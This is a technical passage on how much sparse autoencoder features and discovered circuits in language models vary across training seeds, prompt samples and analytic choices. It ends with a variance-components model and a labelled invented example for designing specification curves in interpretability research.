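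Unstable features were concentrated in fewer dimensions than stable ones. In sets of equal size, unstable features effectively filled about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions of GPT-2's activations, while stable features filled about 620. A simple classifier trained to recognise unstable directions in one run did almost as well on another run. The main directions of the unstable subspace in one run also captured the unstable features of other runs nearly as well as those of the same run.

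Subspaces this large overlap considerably by chance. A random 450-dimensional subspace captures on average 450/768, or 59%, of the squared length of any vector in the space. An analyst who reports that two runs share a subspace should therefore also give the chance level, because an overlap of 60% could otherwise look like evidence of agreement.

Gerasimov and colleagues also built an artificial example whose true features they knew. They placed 100 features in a 32-dimensional space, with 80 pointing in general directions and 20 lying in a single plane. Each activation was the sum of eight features. SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time. The features the SAEs learned for the plane had a reappearance probability of only about 0.25, although the subspaces those features spanned were more similar across runs than chance would predict.

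The twenty features were real, and the SAEs found the plane they lie in but not the right directions within it. The activations contained some information about those directions. Gerasimov and colleagues took activations in which only one unstable feature was active, subtracted the contribution of the stable features, and clustered what was left. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the SAE's directions were. This method required knowing how many features to look for, which nobody knows in a real model.

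The artificial example shows that a crowded subspace is enough to make features unstable, but as Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that every unstable feature in GPT-2 has this cause. Some may be directions that appear in one run and are completely absent from another. To tell which is true of a particular feature, such as the one for country names, an analyst would have to check whether a combination of directions in the new run can reproduce it.

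### Why one error bar won't do

Recipes differ too much in their sensitivity to the seed for a curve to use the same error bar for every result. The table gives results from Gerasimov and colleagues for SAEs with 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. ReLU SAEs use the classic L1 penalty, JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate activation threshold for each feature, and HierarchicalTopK SAEs train one dictionary to work at several levels of sparsity.

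| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The unstable share is 0.3% to 0.6% for ReLU SAEs and 5.3% to 11.8% for TopK SAEs. An analyst who estimated run variation from ReLU dictionaries and applied it to TopK ones would probably make the TopK results look far more certain than they are, at least for claims about individual features. Among TopK SAEs, raising the number of active features from 32 to 80 more than doubles the unstable share. Choosing ReLU SAEs for their stability has a drawback, because they explain less of the variance (83%, compared with 89% for a TopK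 SAE with about the same number of active features).

The similarity of dictionaries across seeds also depends on the training objective. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained some SAEs to preserve the model's output instead of reconstructing the activations of one layer. Ordinary ReLU SAEs learned similar features from two seeds, while those trained only to preserve the output learned quite different ones. The features became similar across seeds again when the SAEs also had to preserve the activations of later layers. Apparently, many dictionaries can produce the same output, and the extra requirement rules some of them out.

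The effect of dictionary size is less consistent. Paulo and Belrose found that larger dictionaries overlap less. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), two runs match on 91.8% of features at a dictionary size of 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768, though the largest SAEs also had twice as many active features as the others. Gerasimov and colleagues found a similar pattern at layer 7 of Pythia 160M, where the share of unstable features rose from 6% to 47% as they increased the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features. But at layer 4 of GPT-2, the share fell from 22% to 9% over the same range. An analyst who includes dictionary size in her specification curve therefore can't use a general rule to correct for its effect on variation between runs, and has to train several runs at each size.

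### More training does not remove run variation

Gerasimov and colleagues found that training on more text reduced run variation but did not make it negligible. They trained SAEs with their main recipe on between 10 million and 10 billion tokens, and the unstable share fell early on, then levelled off at about 8%. Run variation therefore differed from ordinary sampling error, which shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

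The figure in the table was 9.8%, for SAEs trained on 1 billion tokens. If it shrank like the standard error of an average, a sample ten times larger would have reduced it by a factor of √10, to about 3%. The stable share kept rising with more training, but by smaller and smaller amounts, so longer training makes the runs agree more, though not completely.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, provide a theoretical reason to expect this. They prove that an SAE trained on a random part of the data will end up with the same features as one trained on all of it, as the amount of data grows, if four conditions hold:

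- Both SAEs have the same training objective.
- The average loss on each sample approaches the true average loss.
- Training gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss.
- All dictionaries with the lowest loss contain the same features, apart from their order.

More data helps with the second condition, but it can't make the last condition true if rotating an SAE's features within a plane doesn't increase the loss. The third condition is also doubtful because the loss isn't convex.

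The amount of text is part of the training recipe, like the number of active features, so its effect on variation between runs has to be measured. Training on ten times as much text doesn't by itself justify making a specification's error bar √10 times narrower.

### The matching rule is a choice

The share of features that two runs have in common depends on what counts as a match. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees. This is much closer than chance, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of around 0.04. But the two directions still differ considerably, because only about half of the squared length of one lies along the other.

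A researcher could defend 0.7 as strict enough to exclude coincidences, or argue for 0.9 because matched features should be nearly interchangeable. By the first test for telling choices from draws, the threshold is therefore an analytic choice. Its effect can be large. In one of their comparisons, Ghosh and colleagues matched SAEs trained on 50 million tokens with references trained on 500 million, for the language model Qwen3-8B. They did this for ReLU SAEs and for BatchTopK SAEs, which limit the number of active features per batch of tokens instead of per token:

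| Threshold | ReLU | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 61.7% | 72.8% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 49.5% |
| 0.7 | 29.5% | 18.2% |

BatchTopK dictionaries appear more reproducible than ReLU ones at a threshold of 0.5 but less reproducible at 0.7, so an analyst who reports only one threshold could reach either conclusion. However, when Gerasimov and colleagues varied the threshold for runs that differed only in their starting weights, the stable share fell for every type of SAE as the threshold rose, but the order of the types stayed the same.

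The threshold is only one part of the rule. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports three measures for each pair of runs: the average cosine between a feature and its nearest neighbour, the share of features whose nearest neighbour has a cosine above 0.7, and a stricter share that also requires the encoder and decoder matchings to agree. It also ignores the sign of the cosine, so opposite directions count as identical. Another researcher might object, because feature strengths in these SAEs can't be negative, so opposite directions change the activation in opposite ways.

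If the outcome on the curve is the share of matched features or the effect of a matched feature, the matching rule should have its own row. This requires no extra training, because the analyst can apply every rule to the same trained dictionaries. Applying every rule to every run also crosses the two factors, so the analyst can tell whether a result changed because of the rule or the run.

### What can be averaged over runs

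Some results, such as reconstruction error, mean the same thing in every run, so they can be averaged. If five runs have errors of 0.10, 0.12, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.09, their average of 0.11 estimates what the recipe typically achieves. The effect of an ablation can also be averaged if a rule defines the ablation without naming a feature. For example, the rule could be to ablate the ten features most active on country names in court citations. It may select different features in each run, but the effect still measures the result of the same rule, so the average supports a claim about the recipe.

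Dictionaries with similar average scores can contain different features. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. For BatchTopK SAEs on the model Gemma 2 2B, only 2.2% of features had a strict match in the reference after 5 million tokens, rising to 28.9% after 50 million. They also scored how much of the model's predictive performance survives when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations. With 16,384 features and about 80 active at a time, the score was 0.979 after 5 million tokens, 0.985 after 50 million and 0.987 for the reference. These dictionaries would look almost identical on a curve of reconstruction scores.

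The SAEs behind the 28.9% differ in the amount of training data and may not differ in their seed at all, so the figure can't be read as an estimate of run variation. Ghosh and colleagues write that they varied only the amount or the selection of activations within each comparison. In two of the three matched feature pairs they list as examples, the feature has the same position in both dictionaries (number 2782 in one pair and 1507 in the other). Independent starting weights would almost never produce this with at least 16,384 features per dictionary, so the SAEs probably started from the same weights.

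If so, SAEs with different seeds would probably have had even fewer features in common. The shared starting weights could also explain why, after 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings agreed on a partner for 67% of features, although so few of the partners were close. The matching may have picked up traces of those weights rather than a common meaning. In one of the pairs that kept its position, the similarity was below 0.2, and the explanations were about the word "average" in one dictionary and mathematical formatting in the other. To interpret the 28.9%, we would also need to know how many features two 500-million-token runs share when they start from different seeds, since even those would not match completely.

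Another score in the same experiments measures how well researchers can remove a model's knowledge of a subject by suppressing features. For the same BatchTopK recipe, it was 0.041, 0.101, 0.024 and 0.065 as the training data increased from 5 million to 500 million tokens. Each number comes from one training run, so the differences could be due to the amount of data or to chance, but on a specification curve they would look like an effect of the amount of data. Ghosh and colleagues test whether differences are consistent across several recipes, but this doesn't show how much any one recipe varies between runs.

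The identity of a feature can't be averaged in this way, and matching features first helps only if the matched features are close. The average of two directions with cosine c has a cosine of √((1 + c)/2) with each of them. If the directions are unrelated (c = 0), this is 0.71, so their average would count as a match for both under the 0.7 rule, even though neither run learned it.

A claim about the identity of features needs a different kind of comparison, and the right one depends on the claim.

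One-to-one matching supports a claim about two particular dictionaries. An analyst can use it to find a counterpart in her own dictionary for a feature in a released one, and then check whether ablating the two has similar effects, since features with a cosine similarity of 0.7 can still behave differently. But one successful match is little evidence of what a third run would contain.

For a claim about new runs, she needs the reappearance probability. If the country-name feature has a probability of 0.9, someone who repeats her training will probably find it. If the probability is 0.1, her finding may be correct for her dictionary, but others should not expect to reproduce it. With five runs, she has four comparisons for each feature, so the estimate can only be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A feature with a true probability of 0.5 would reappear in none of the four about 6% of the time. Four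 comparisons are enough to tell features that nearly always recur from those that rarely do, but not to rank the ones in between.

Subspace comparison suits claims that don't depend on particular directions. Suppose several features respond to different parts of legal citations, and each run divides the work between them differently. A researcher could ablate the whole subspace in each run and average the effects, because the intervention would be roughly the same each time. This would support the claim that the layer represents legal citations in a certain region of its activations, but not a claim about what any single direction in that region represents. She would also have to choose the number of dimensions, which is another analytic choice.

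The last option is to combine the runs into one dictionary. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, and kept the 16,384 features with the highest reappearance probabilities. They then trained the resulting dictionary briefly, on about 2 million tokens. It explained almost as much variance as an ordinary dictionary. It scored slightly higher on automatic interpretability (0.850 compared with 0.818) and somewhat lower on two tests of how precisely features can be used to change the model's behaviour. A dictionary can therefore consist mostly of recurrent features and still reconstruct activations almost as well. A dictionary built from the features with the lowest reappearance probabilities did much worse.

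Pooling features across runs can misrepresent how many are stable. Suppose 100 features appear in every run, and another 1,000 each appear in one run out of ten. Each dictionary then has about 100 features of each kind, and the mean probability that one of its features reappears in another run is 0.55. In a pool of many runs, however, about 91% of the distinct features are of the rare kind. The 0.55 describes a typical dictionary, while the 91% describes everything the recipe might produce.

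A pooled dictionary also doesn't remove run variation from the curve. Building one involves several runs, a selection step and more training, and during that further training some of the features drifted towards directions with lower reappearance probabilities. Pooling is a defensible method, so it belongs on the curve as a specification alongside single-run dictionaries. Measuring how much its results vary would require several pooled dictionaries, each built from its own set of runs.

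## How much circuits differ between prompt samples

Circuit discovery usually involves no training of its own, so running the same code on the same prompts gives the same circuit. Random variation comes from the sampling of prompts. Méloux and colleagues studied how much this sampling affects the circuits found by EAP-IG, a widely used method that uses gradients to estimate the importance of every connection in a model. They tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, a newer and larger model, one of which had extra training to follow instructions.

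They used three tasks. The first is the name task described earlier, usually called indirect object identification (IOI). In the second, Greater-Than, the model has to complete "The plan lasted from the year 1142 to the year 11" with two digits greater than 42. The third is subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose the verb form that matches a singular or plural noun.

### From scores to a circuit

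The score S(e, x, x′) is the importance of connection e for one pair of clean and corrupted prompts. A claim about the whole task is about the population score,

s(e) = E[S(e, x, x′)],

where the expectation is over all the prompt pairs that the task could produce. The analyst has only n of these pairs, so she estimates the population score by the average

ŝ(e) = (1/n) Σᵢ S(e, xᵢ, xᵢ′).

She then applies a selection rule A to the estimated scores ŝ of all connections to get her circuit, Ĉ = A(ŝ). The circuit can change if new prompts change the estimates, or if she changes how she computes the scores or selects from them. Méloux and colleagues call sensitivity to resampled data "variance" and sensitivity to a changed method "robustness". These correspond roughly to prompt-sampling variation and analytic variation.

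Connection scores vary considerably from one prompt pair to the next. When Méloux and colleagues computed them exactly in GPT-2 small, by patching each connection, the standard deviation was about half the mean. With the gradient approximation, it was often larger than the mean. The approximation generally lowers both the mean and the standard deviation, but it lowers the mean proportionally more, so the relative spread goes up.

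With 100 prompt pairs, a standard deviation of half the mean gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. The selection rule can still turn such small errors into large changes in the circuit. Suppose two connections have population scores of 0.100 and 0.098, and the circuit has room for only one. If their errors are independent, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.007, so the weaker connection is selected in about 39% of samples. With 10,000 prompt pairs, this would happen in about 0.2% of samples. GPT-2 small has more than 32,000 connections, so many near the cut-off may have scores this close.

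Méloux and colleagues' selection rule can magnify the effect. It starts with the 30 connections with the highest absolute scores and adds more, up to 2,000, until they include a path from the model's input to its output. Many of the resulting circuits have far fewer than 30 connections, so the procedure evidently drops those that lie on no such path. If one connection misses the cut-off, it can break a path, and the procedure may then drop the other connections on that path too.

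### Three ways to change the prompts

Méloux and colleagues changed the prompts in three ways and measured how similar the resulting circuits were, using the Jaccard index of each pair of circuits:

- Bootstrap samples: they drew prompts from the original dataset with replacement, so that some appeared several times and others not at all. They made 100 datasets this way.
- New datasets: they generated fresh prompts for the same task.
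- Paraphrases: they reworded the existing prompts.

The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 for bootstrap samples, 0.790 for new datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. These averages don't cover the same cases, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. The first two cover eight combinations of model and task, and the third covers five. One of the three missing combinations is subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, where the circuit consists of a single connection and the Jaccard index is 1.00 for both bootstrap samples and new datasets. Restricting all three averages to the five shared combinations makes the bootstrap figure noticeably worse:

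| Change of prompts | Mean Jaccard, all combinations | Mean Jaccard, shared five |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples | 0.561 | 0.43 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.75 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.80 |

An average can also hide how circuits disagree. For IOI in Llama-3.2-1B, the index has a mean of 0.39 over bootstrap samples and a standard deviation of 0.33, so some pairs of circuits must be quite similar and others nearly disjoint. In GPT-2 small, the distribution of the index seems to have several peaks. Méloux and colleagues think the method may be repeatedly finding the same few distinct circuits. Reporting only the mean would suggest variations on a single circuit.

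The high figure for paraphrases doesn't show that wording is unimportant. Paraphrased prompts presumably keep their names or years, so the datasets have more in common than two fresh samples do. The paraphrases may also have changed the wording only a little. Wu and colleagues found that different templates for the same task activate distinct circuits, so they ran circuit discovery separately for each template. Rewording one set of prompts is therefore a poor substitute for sampling templates.

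### Why the bootstrap gives less similar circuits

Bootstrap samples and new datasets are both meant to show how much a circuit depends on the sample of prompts, so it is odd that their means differ so much, at 0.43 and 0.75 respectively.

The repeated prompts in bootstrap samples aren't enough to explain the gap. A bootstrap sample of n prompts contains only about 63% of the original ones, since each has a chance of about 1/e of being left out. But if the prompts have variance σ², the difference between the averages of two bootstrap samples from one dataset has a variance of about 2σ²/n. This is the same as for two fresh datasets of n prompts, whose variation the repeats are meant to imitate.

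Bootstrap samples imitate fresh datasets less exactly once a selection rule is applied. Suppose one connection leads another by two standard errors in the population. Two fresh datasets then give the same choice between them about 96% of the time, but two bootstrap samples do so only about 89% of the time, because both are centred on the original dataset, where the lead may happen to be small. But if the connections are exactly tied in the population, fresh datasets give the same choice half of the time and bootstrap samples two thirds of the time, because the bootstrap samples share whatever lead the original dataset happens to have. Selection could therefore account for some of the gap, but probably not for most of it.

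The number of prompts could matter more. If the new datasets were four times as large as the bootstrap samples, their standard errors would be half as large and their circuits would be more alike. Méloux and colleagues don't give the number of prompts per dataset, so we can't check this. Knowing that there were 100 bootstrap datasets doesn't help, because that number affects only how precisely we know the average Jaccard index, not how similar the circuits are.

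The original and the new prompts may also come from different populations. For IOI, Méloux and colleagues took the original dataset from one earlier paper and the program that generates new prompts from another. The circuits' error rates suggest that this made a difference. The error of a circuit is the share of prompts on which it predicts something different from the full model. For IOI, the error was as follows, with the first column showing a standard version of the method applied once to the original dataset:

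| Model | Original dataset | Bootstrap samples | New datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.22 |

Resampling left the error almost unchanged, while the new datasets reduced it by a factor of three or four. Something about the original IOI prompts seems to make circuits harder to find, and every bootstrap sample shares it. But this can't fully explain why the Jaccard index is higher on new datasets. For Greater-Than, the two Llama models have similar errors on bootstrap samples and new datasets (0.21 and 0.24 for one, 0.21 and 0.18 for the other), yet the index rises from 0.42 to 0.74 for the first and from 0.33 to 0.51 for the second.

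So an analyst can't use either 0.561 or 0.790 as a general estimate of prompt-sampling variation for her own curve. She would do better to generate several new datasets of the size she plans to use, and then bootstrap one of them. If the new datasets and the bootstrap samples give similar Jaccard indices, the bootstrap is a reasonable substitute for tasks where she has a fixed list of prompts and can't generate more.

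The choice of method also affects how much circuits differ between prompt samples. Wu and colleagues developed an alternative to EAP-IG called CEAP and compared the two on four models, from GPT-2 small to Pythia-2.8B. CEAP circuits from different prompt samples were at least as similar to each other as EAP-IG circuits were, and both methods' circuits reproduced the models' behaviour about equally well. Some of the variation in EAP-IG circuits is therefore avoidable, and a specification curve that includes both methods shouldn't give them the same error bar.

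### Comparing prompts with methods

Méloux and colleagues also kept the prompts fixed and ran seven versions of the method, which differed in how they computed scores, combined scores over prompts, or intervened on the model. For each task, they compared the other circuits with the median circuit, the most central of the seven. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the overlap was as low as 0.086 for Greater-Than and 0.071 for IOI. We can work out from the circuit sizes that the two Greater-Than circuits, with 28 and ten connections, share three, and the two IOI circuits, with six and nine connections, share one.

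It is tempting to set 0.086 beside the bootstrap figure of 0.561 and conclude that the method matters far more than the prompts. But 0.561 is an average over all pairs of circuits in eight combinations of model and task, while 0.086 is the lowest of six comparisons with a central circuit, in a single model and task. A fairer comparison uses the same model and task for both and averages the six overlaps:

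| Task | Bootstrap, mean of pairs | Method, mean overlap with median circuit | Method, lowest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.086 |
| IOI | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.071 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.531 |

The first two columns are now almost the same, but they don't measure quite the same thing, because a circuit usually overlaps more with a central circuit than with one chosen at random. The effect of the method is therefore probably somewhat larger than it appears in the table. To compare the two sources properly, the analyst would have to run every method on every sample of prompts and calculate the same statistic for both.

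The Jaccard index also mixes differences in circuit size with differences in which connections are chosen, because circuits of very different sizes can't have a high index even when one contains the other. In Llama-3.2-1B, one version of the method found an IOI circuit with 448 connections, and its Jaccard index with the median circuit of seven connections was 0.016. This is 7/448, so the large circuit contains all seven connections and the low index comes entirely from the difference in size. An analyst can separate the two kinds of difference by fixing the number of connections, or by also reporting what share of the smaller circuit lies inside the larger one.

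### The corrupted prompt

The corrupted prompt x′ was one of the ambiguous cases at the start. How much of it is left to chance depends on the task. For IOI, Méloux and colleagues replace a name in the second sentence with a random one, so the rule is an analytic choice but the replacement name is sampled. For Greater-Than, they replace the last two digits of the starting year with "01", and for subject-verb agreement they switch the noun between singular and plural. Once an analyst adopts either of these rules, chance plays no part, because each clean prompt has only one corrupted version.

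Random-noise corruption has the form x′ = x + aε, where the analyst chooses the amplitude a and the noise ε is sampled. Méloux and colleagues varied the amplitude from 0.01 to 5 in GPT-2 small. Stronger noise generally made the circuits less accurate and less similar. Above 0.5 they became more similar again, but they performed poorly, so an analyst who looked for the most stable circuit could end up with one that performs badly. This is another reason to give the amplitude its own row on the curve and to report accuracy next to stability.

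More prompts reduce the variation from noise draws if each prompt has its own noise. With n prompts and m independent noise draws for each, the variance of an average score is

σ²(prompt)/n + σ²(noise)/(nm).

Adding prompts reduces both terms, while adding noise draws per prompt reduces only the second. If the analyst adds the same noise vector to every prompt, its effect won't average out however many prompts she uses. The vector is like the single dictionary in the earlier example, and she needs several vectors to measure its influence.

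Using more prompts can't remove the differences between results from different kinds of corruption or ablation. It also can't correct an error in the gradient approximation. If the approximation's average differs from the exact score, more prompts bring the estimate closer to that average rather than to the exact score.

### Different circuits that work equally well

When two samples of prompts give different circuits, both circuits may adequately describe a model that can do the task in more than one way. Méloux and colleagues therefore distinguish instability from non-identifiability. A method is unstable if it returns different circuits when the data or settings change slightly. Non-identifiability means that several circuits meet the criteria equally well, so even perfect measurements wouldn't determine which one to choose.

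Unstable results and multiple adequate circuits can each occur without the other. A method could be perfectly stable because it always picks the same one of many adequate circuits, so a high Jaccard index isn't evidence that the circuit is unique. A model might also have only one adequate circuit, which a method keeps missing because it has too few prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) points out that much of the field assumes circuits are unique. It gives the example of benchmarks that score a circuit by its similarity to a reference circuit, which would penalise a different circuit that works just as well.

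An analyst can tell the two apart by testing each circuit on prompts from the other samples. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* for a copying task, in which the model reads a sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and has to continue with "D". They filled the sequences with random words from one of four frequency bands, from rare to common, or from a mixture of all four. For each of the five conditions, they generated three separate datasets, with 1,050 sequences for finding the circuit and 225 for testing it. They found one circuit per dataset in each of five Pythia models, for a total of 75.

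Their method, ACDC, works differently from EAP-IG. It removes connections one at a time, as long as the model's output stays close enough to the original. They also ran EAP-IG on the same datasets and kept the same number of connections, so their study allows the comparison between prompts and methods that the earlier figures did not. The table gives the mean Jaccard index for each kind of change:

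| Model | New dataset, same band | Different band | Different method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 0.60 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 0.42 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 0.32 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 0.36 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 0.28 |

Most of the structural difference between bands also appears between two datasets from the same band. For Pythia-1.4B, the overlap is about 0.37 between bands and about 0.39 within a band. An analyst who drew only one dataset per band would see only the first figure, and might conclude that the model handles rare and common words with different circuits. Changing the method has a clearer effect, but the EAP-IG circuits of this size performed badly in all but the smallest models, so some of the difference may come from comparing a good circuit with a poor one.

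The ACDC circuits performed almost identically despite their different connections. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a circuit on another dataset from the same band, its accuracy averaged 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own dataset, depending on the model. They used a strict test that keeps only the selected connections. A common alternative keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. This looser test raised the accuracy of the connections found in all five conditions by 22 to 85 percentage points, so two circuits might perform equally well under it only because it restores many of the connections they left out.

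Equal accuracy doesn't prove that two circuits work the same way. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports on 30 small recurrent networks trained to track whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were 100% accurate, but the smallest set of units that carried the relevant information contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. To test for a shared mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues also swapped internal activations between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in activations at least 94% of the time, almost as often as when both prompts came from the same band. They also trained small models that used two different rules and confirmed that their tests could detect the difference. Their evidence for a common mechanism is fairly strong for this copying task, but they didn't test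 for differences between token positions or between features within a component.

Whether this variation matters depends on the estimand, as it did for dictionaries. A claim that a certain connection belongs to the circuit is sensitive to the sample of prompts, but a claim that some small circuit is sufficient may not be. *Same behavior, different mechanism* makes the second kind of claim precise by testing all 16,384 subsets of 14 attention heads in GPT-2 small on IOI. The claim that k heads are enough is true if at least one subset of k or fewer heads passes the test, so two analysts can find different subsets and both be right.

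Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose a mean Jaccard index of 0.8 as the threshold for a stable circuit. Only one of their eight combinations, whose circuit has a single connection, meets it under the bootstrap. None of the five Pythia models reaches 0.8 between datasets from the same band, even though their circuits are nearly interchangeable in performance. The threshold is also harder for small circuits to meet. Replacing one connection out of seven gives an index of 6/8, or 0.75, while replacing two out of twenty gives 18/22, or 0.82. Missing the threshold is therefore a good reason for caution about claims that involve particular connections, but it is poor evidence that a circuit doesn't work.

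An analyst who combines circuits from several samples into one can lose much of their accuracy by keeping only the connections that appear every time. In experiments by Bayat Makou and colleagues on Pythia-1.4B, the connections that appeared in all five conditions had only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. When the model has several routes for the same information, the circuit from each sample may include a different one, and keeping only the common connections can remove them all. Keeping the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy in the four larger models. For repeated datasets from the same condition, a majority vote over the three circuits improved accuracy by about five percentage points. The analyst can also report how often each connection appears, the equivalent of a feature's reappearance probability, although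 with three datasets she can distinguish only connections that appear once, twice or every time.

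## Designing the runs and estimating each source of variation

Every result in a specification curve for a claim about dictionaries depends on a particular training run and a particular sample of prompts. An analyst can separate seed and sampling variability from the effects of her analytic choices only if she plans for it before training. If she trains only one dictionary per specification, she cannot later determine whether two specifications differ because of their recipes or because of their seeds.

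### A model of one result

The simplest case is a result that means the same thing in every run, such as the effect of ablating the ten features most active on country names.

If she measures the effect on each prompt separately, she can write the result for prompt p in run r of specification s as

yₛᵣₚ = μ + aₛ + tₛᵣ + qₚ + hₛₚ + eₛᵣₚ.

The terms are:

- μ, the overall mean.
- aₛ, the specification effect, which is how far the specification's long-run average lies above or below μ.
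- tₛᵣ, the effect of the training run. Runs are nested in specifications, so run 1 of one specification has nothing to do with run 1 of another.
- qₚ, the prompt effect. Some prompts give a larger result under every specification.
- hₛₚ, the specification-by-prompt interaction. Some prompts give a larger result only under certain specifications.
- eₛᵣₚ, the remainder.

The remainder mostly reflects runs that do better on some prompts than others, as when one dictionary happens to represent "Canada" well and "Peru" badly. It isn't measurement error in the usual sense, because testing the same dictionary twice on the same prompt normally gives the same number.

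The specification effects are fixed, because the analyst chose the specifications. The other effects are random, and the model assumes that they are independent and average zero. Suppose she trains R runs of each specification and tests them all on the same n prompts. The mean for a specification is then μ + aₛ plus an average of R run effects, an average of n prompt effects, an average of n interactions and an average of Rn remainders. The average of k independent terms has 1/k of the variance of one term, and the variances of independent terms add up, so

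Var(ȳₛ) = σ²(run)/R + σ²(prompt)/n + σ²(interaction)/n + σ²(remainder)/(Rn).

More runs reduce the first and last terms, and more prompts reduce all but the first.

### What widens the curve and what moves it

This variance describes how much one specification's mean would change if the analyst repeated the whole experiment. A curve also shows differences between specifications, and the variance of those differences depends on which draws the specifications share.

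Each specification has its own runs, so chance raises some means and lowers others, which widens the curve. But if every specification uses the same prompts, the average of the prompt effects is the same number for all of them. An unusually easy set of prompts then moves the whole curve up without changing its width. The expected variance between the specification means is therefore

σ²(spec) + σ²(run)/R + σ²(interaction)/n + σ²(remainder)/(Rn),

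where σ²(spec) is the variance of the specification effects. The prompt variance has dropped out. Prompts still affect the shape of the curve a little through the interaction, because an unusual sample may favour some specifications over others.

For example, suppose the standard deviations are 0.2 for runs, 0.5 for prompts, 0.2 for the interaction and 0.3 for the remainder. With five runs and 100 shared prompts, the chance error specific to each specification has a standard deviation of about 0.09, and the error they share has one of 0.05. With one run, the standard deviation of the specific error rises to 0.20, while that of the shared error stays at 0.05.

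Using the same prompts for every specification makes comparisons between specifications more precise. The standard error of the difference between two specifications is 0.13 with shared prompts and 0.15 with separate ones, and the gain would be larger if prompts contributed more of the variation and runs less. But all the points can lie above zero partly because of one lucky set of prompts, and a reader could not detect this from the width of the curve. The analyst should therefore also report the uncertainty of the curve's overall height.

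### A worked example

Suppose an analyst trains SAEs with four recipes, five runs each, and tests them on one shared set of prompts. The numbers below are invented, and each is an average effect over the prompts, in logits (the units of the model's output scores).

| Recipe | Effect in each run | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50, 0.40, 0.60, 0.45, 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.10, 0.50, 0.30, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
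| C | 0.50, 0.05, −0.10, 0.20, 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| D | −0.05, 0.25, 0.40, −0.20, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.24 |

The four means have a variance of 0.0292. Some of this is due to chance, since four identical recipes would also give somewhat different means. To find out how much, she calculates the variance between runs within each recipe, which is 0.0063 for A, 0.0250 for B and 0.0563 for both C and D. Their average, the pooled run variance, is 0.0359. A mean of five runs has a fifth of this variance, so the estimate for the recipes themselves is

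σ²(spec) = 0.0292 − 0.0359/5 = 0.0220.

If she had trained only one run per recipe, the expected variance between her four results would have been 0.0220 + 0.0359 = 0.0579. About 62% of that is run variation, which a reader of the one-run curve would mistake for differences between recipes. With five runs per recipe, run variation accounts for about 25% of the variance between the means.

Because she averaged over the prompts first, the run variance includes a small part of the remainder, and the recipe variance includes a small part of the interaction. To separate these, she would need the result for every prompt, so all the results are worth saving.

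The subtraction can also give a negative number, when the means are closer together than expected by chance. Analysts usually report this as zero. It means the runs were too few or too variable to detect a difference between recipes, not that the recipes are the same.

The amount of variation between runs differs widely across recipes, which the pooled variance of 0.0359 doesn't show. Its square root, 0.19, is more than twice the standard deviation of A and well below those of C and D. If she used the pooled variance to draw error bars, every mean would have a standard error of 0.085, whereas the recipes' own runs give 0.035 for A and 0.106 for C and D. The 62% is still a fair average over the four recipes, because each has the same number of runs. But it would be misleading for A, whose five runs all fall between 0.40 and 0.60, or for C, where a single run could easily have the opposite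 sign from the average.

### How little five runs tell

Five runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the run effects follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 2.87 times the estimate. For recipe C, this means that the true standard deviation could be anything from 0.14 to 0.68. The table gives the interval for other numbers of runs:

| Runs | Lower limit | Upper limit |
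|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 × estimate | 31.9 × estimate |
| 3 | 0.52 × estimate | 6.28 × estimate |
| 5 | 0.60 × estimate | 2.87 × estimate |
| 10 | 0.69 × estimate | 1.83 × estimate |
| 20 | 0.76 × estimate | 1.46 × estimate |

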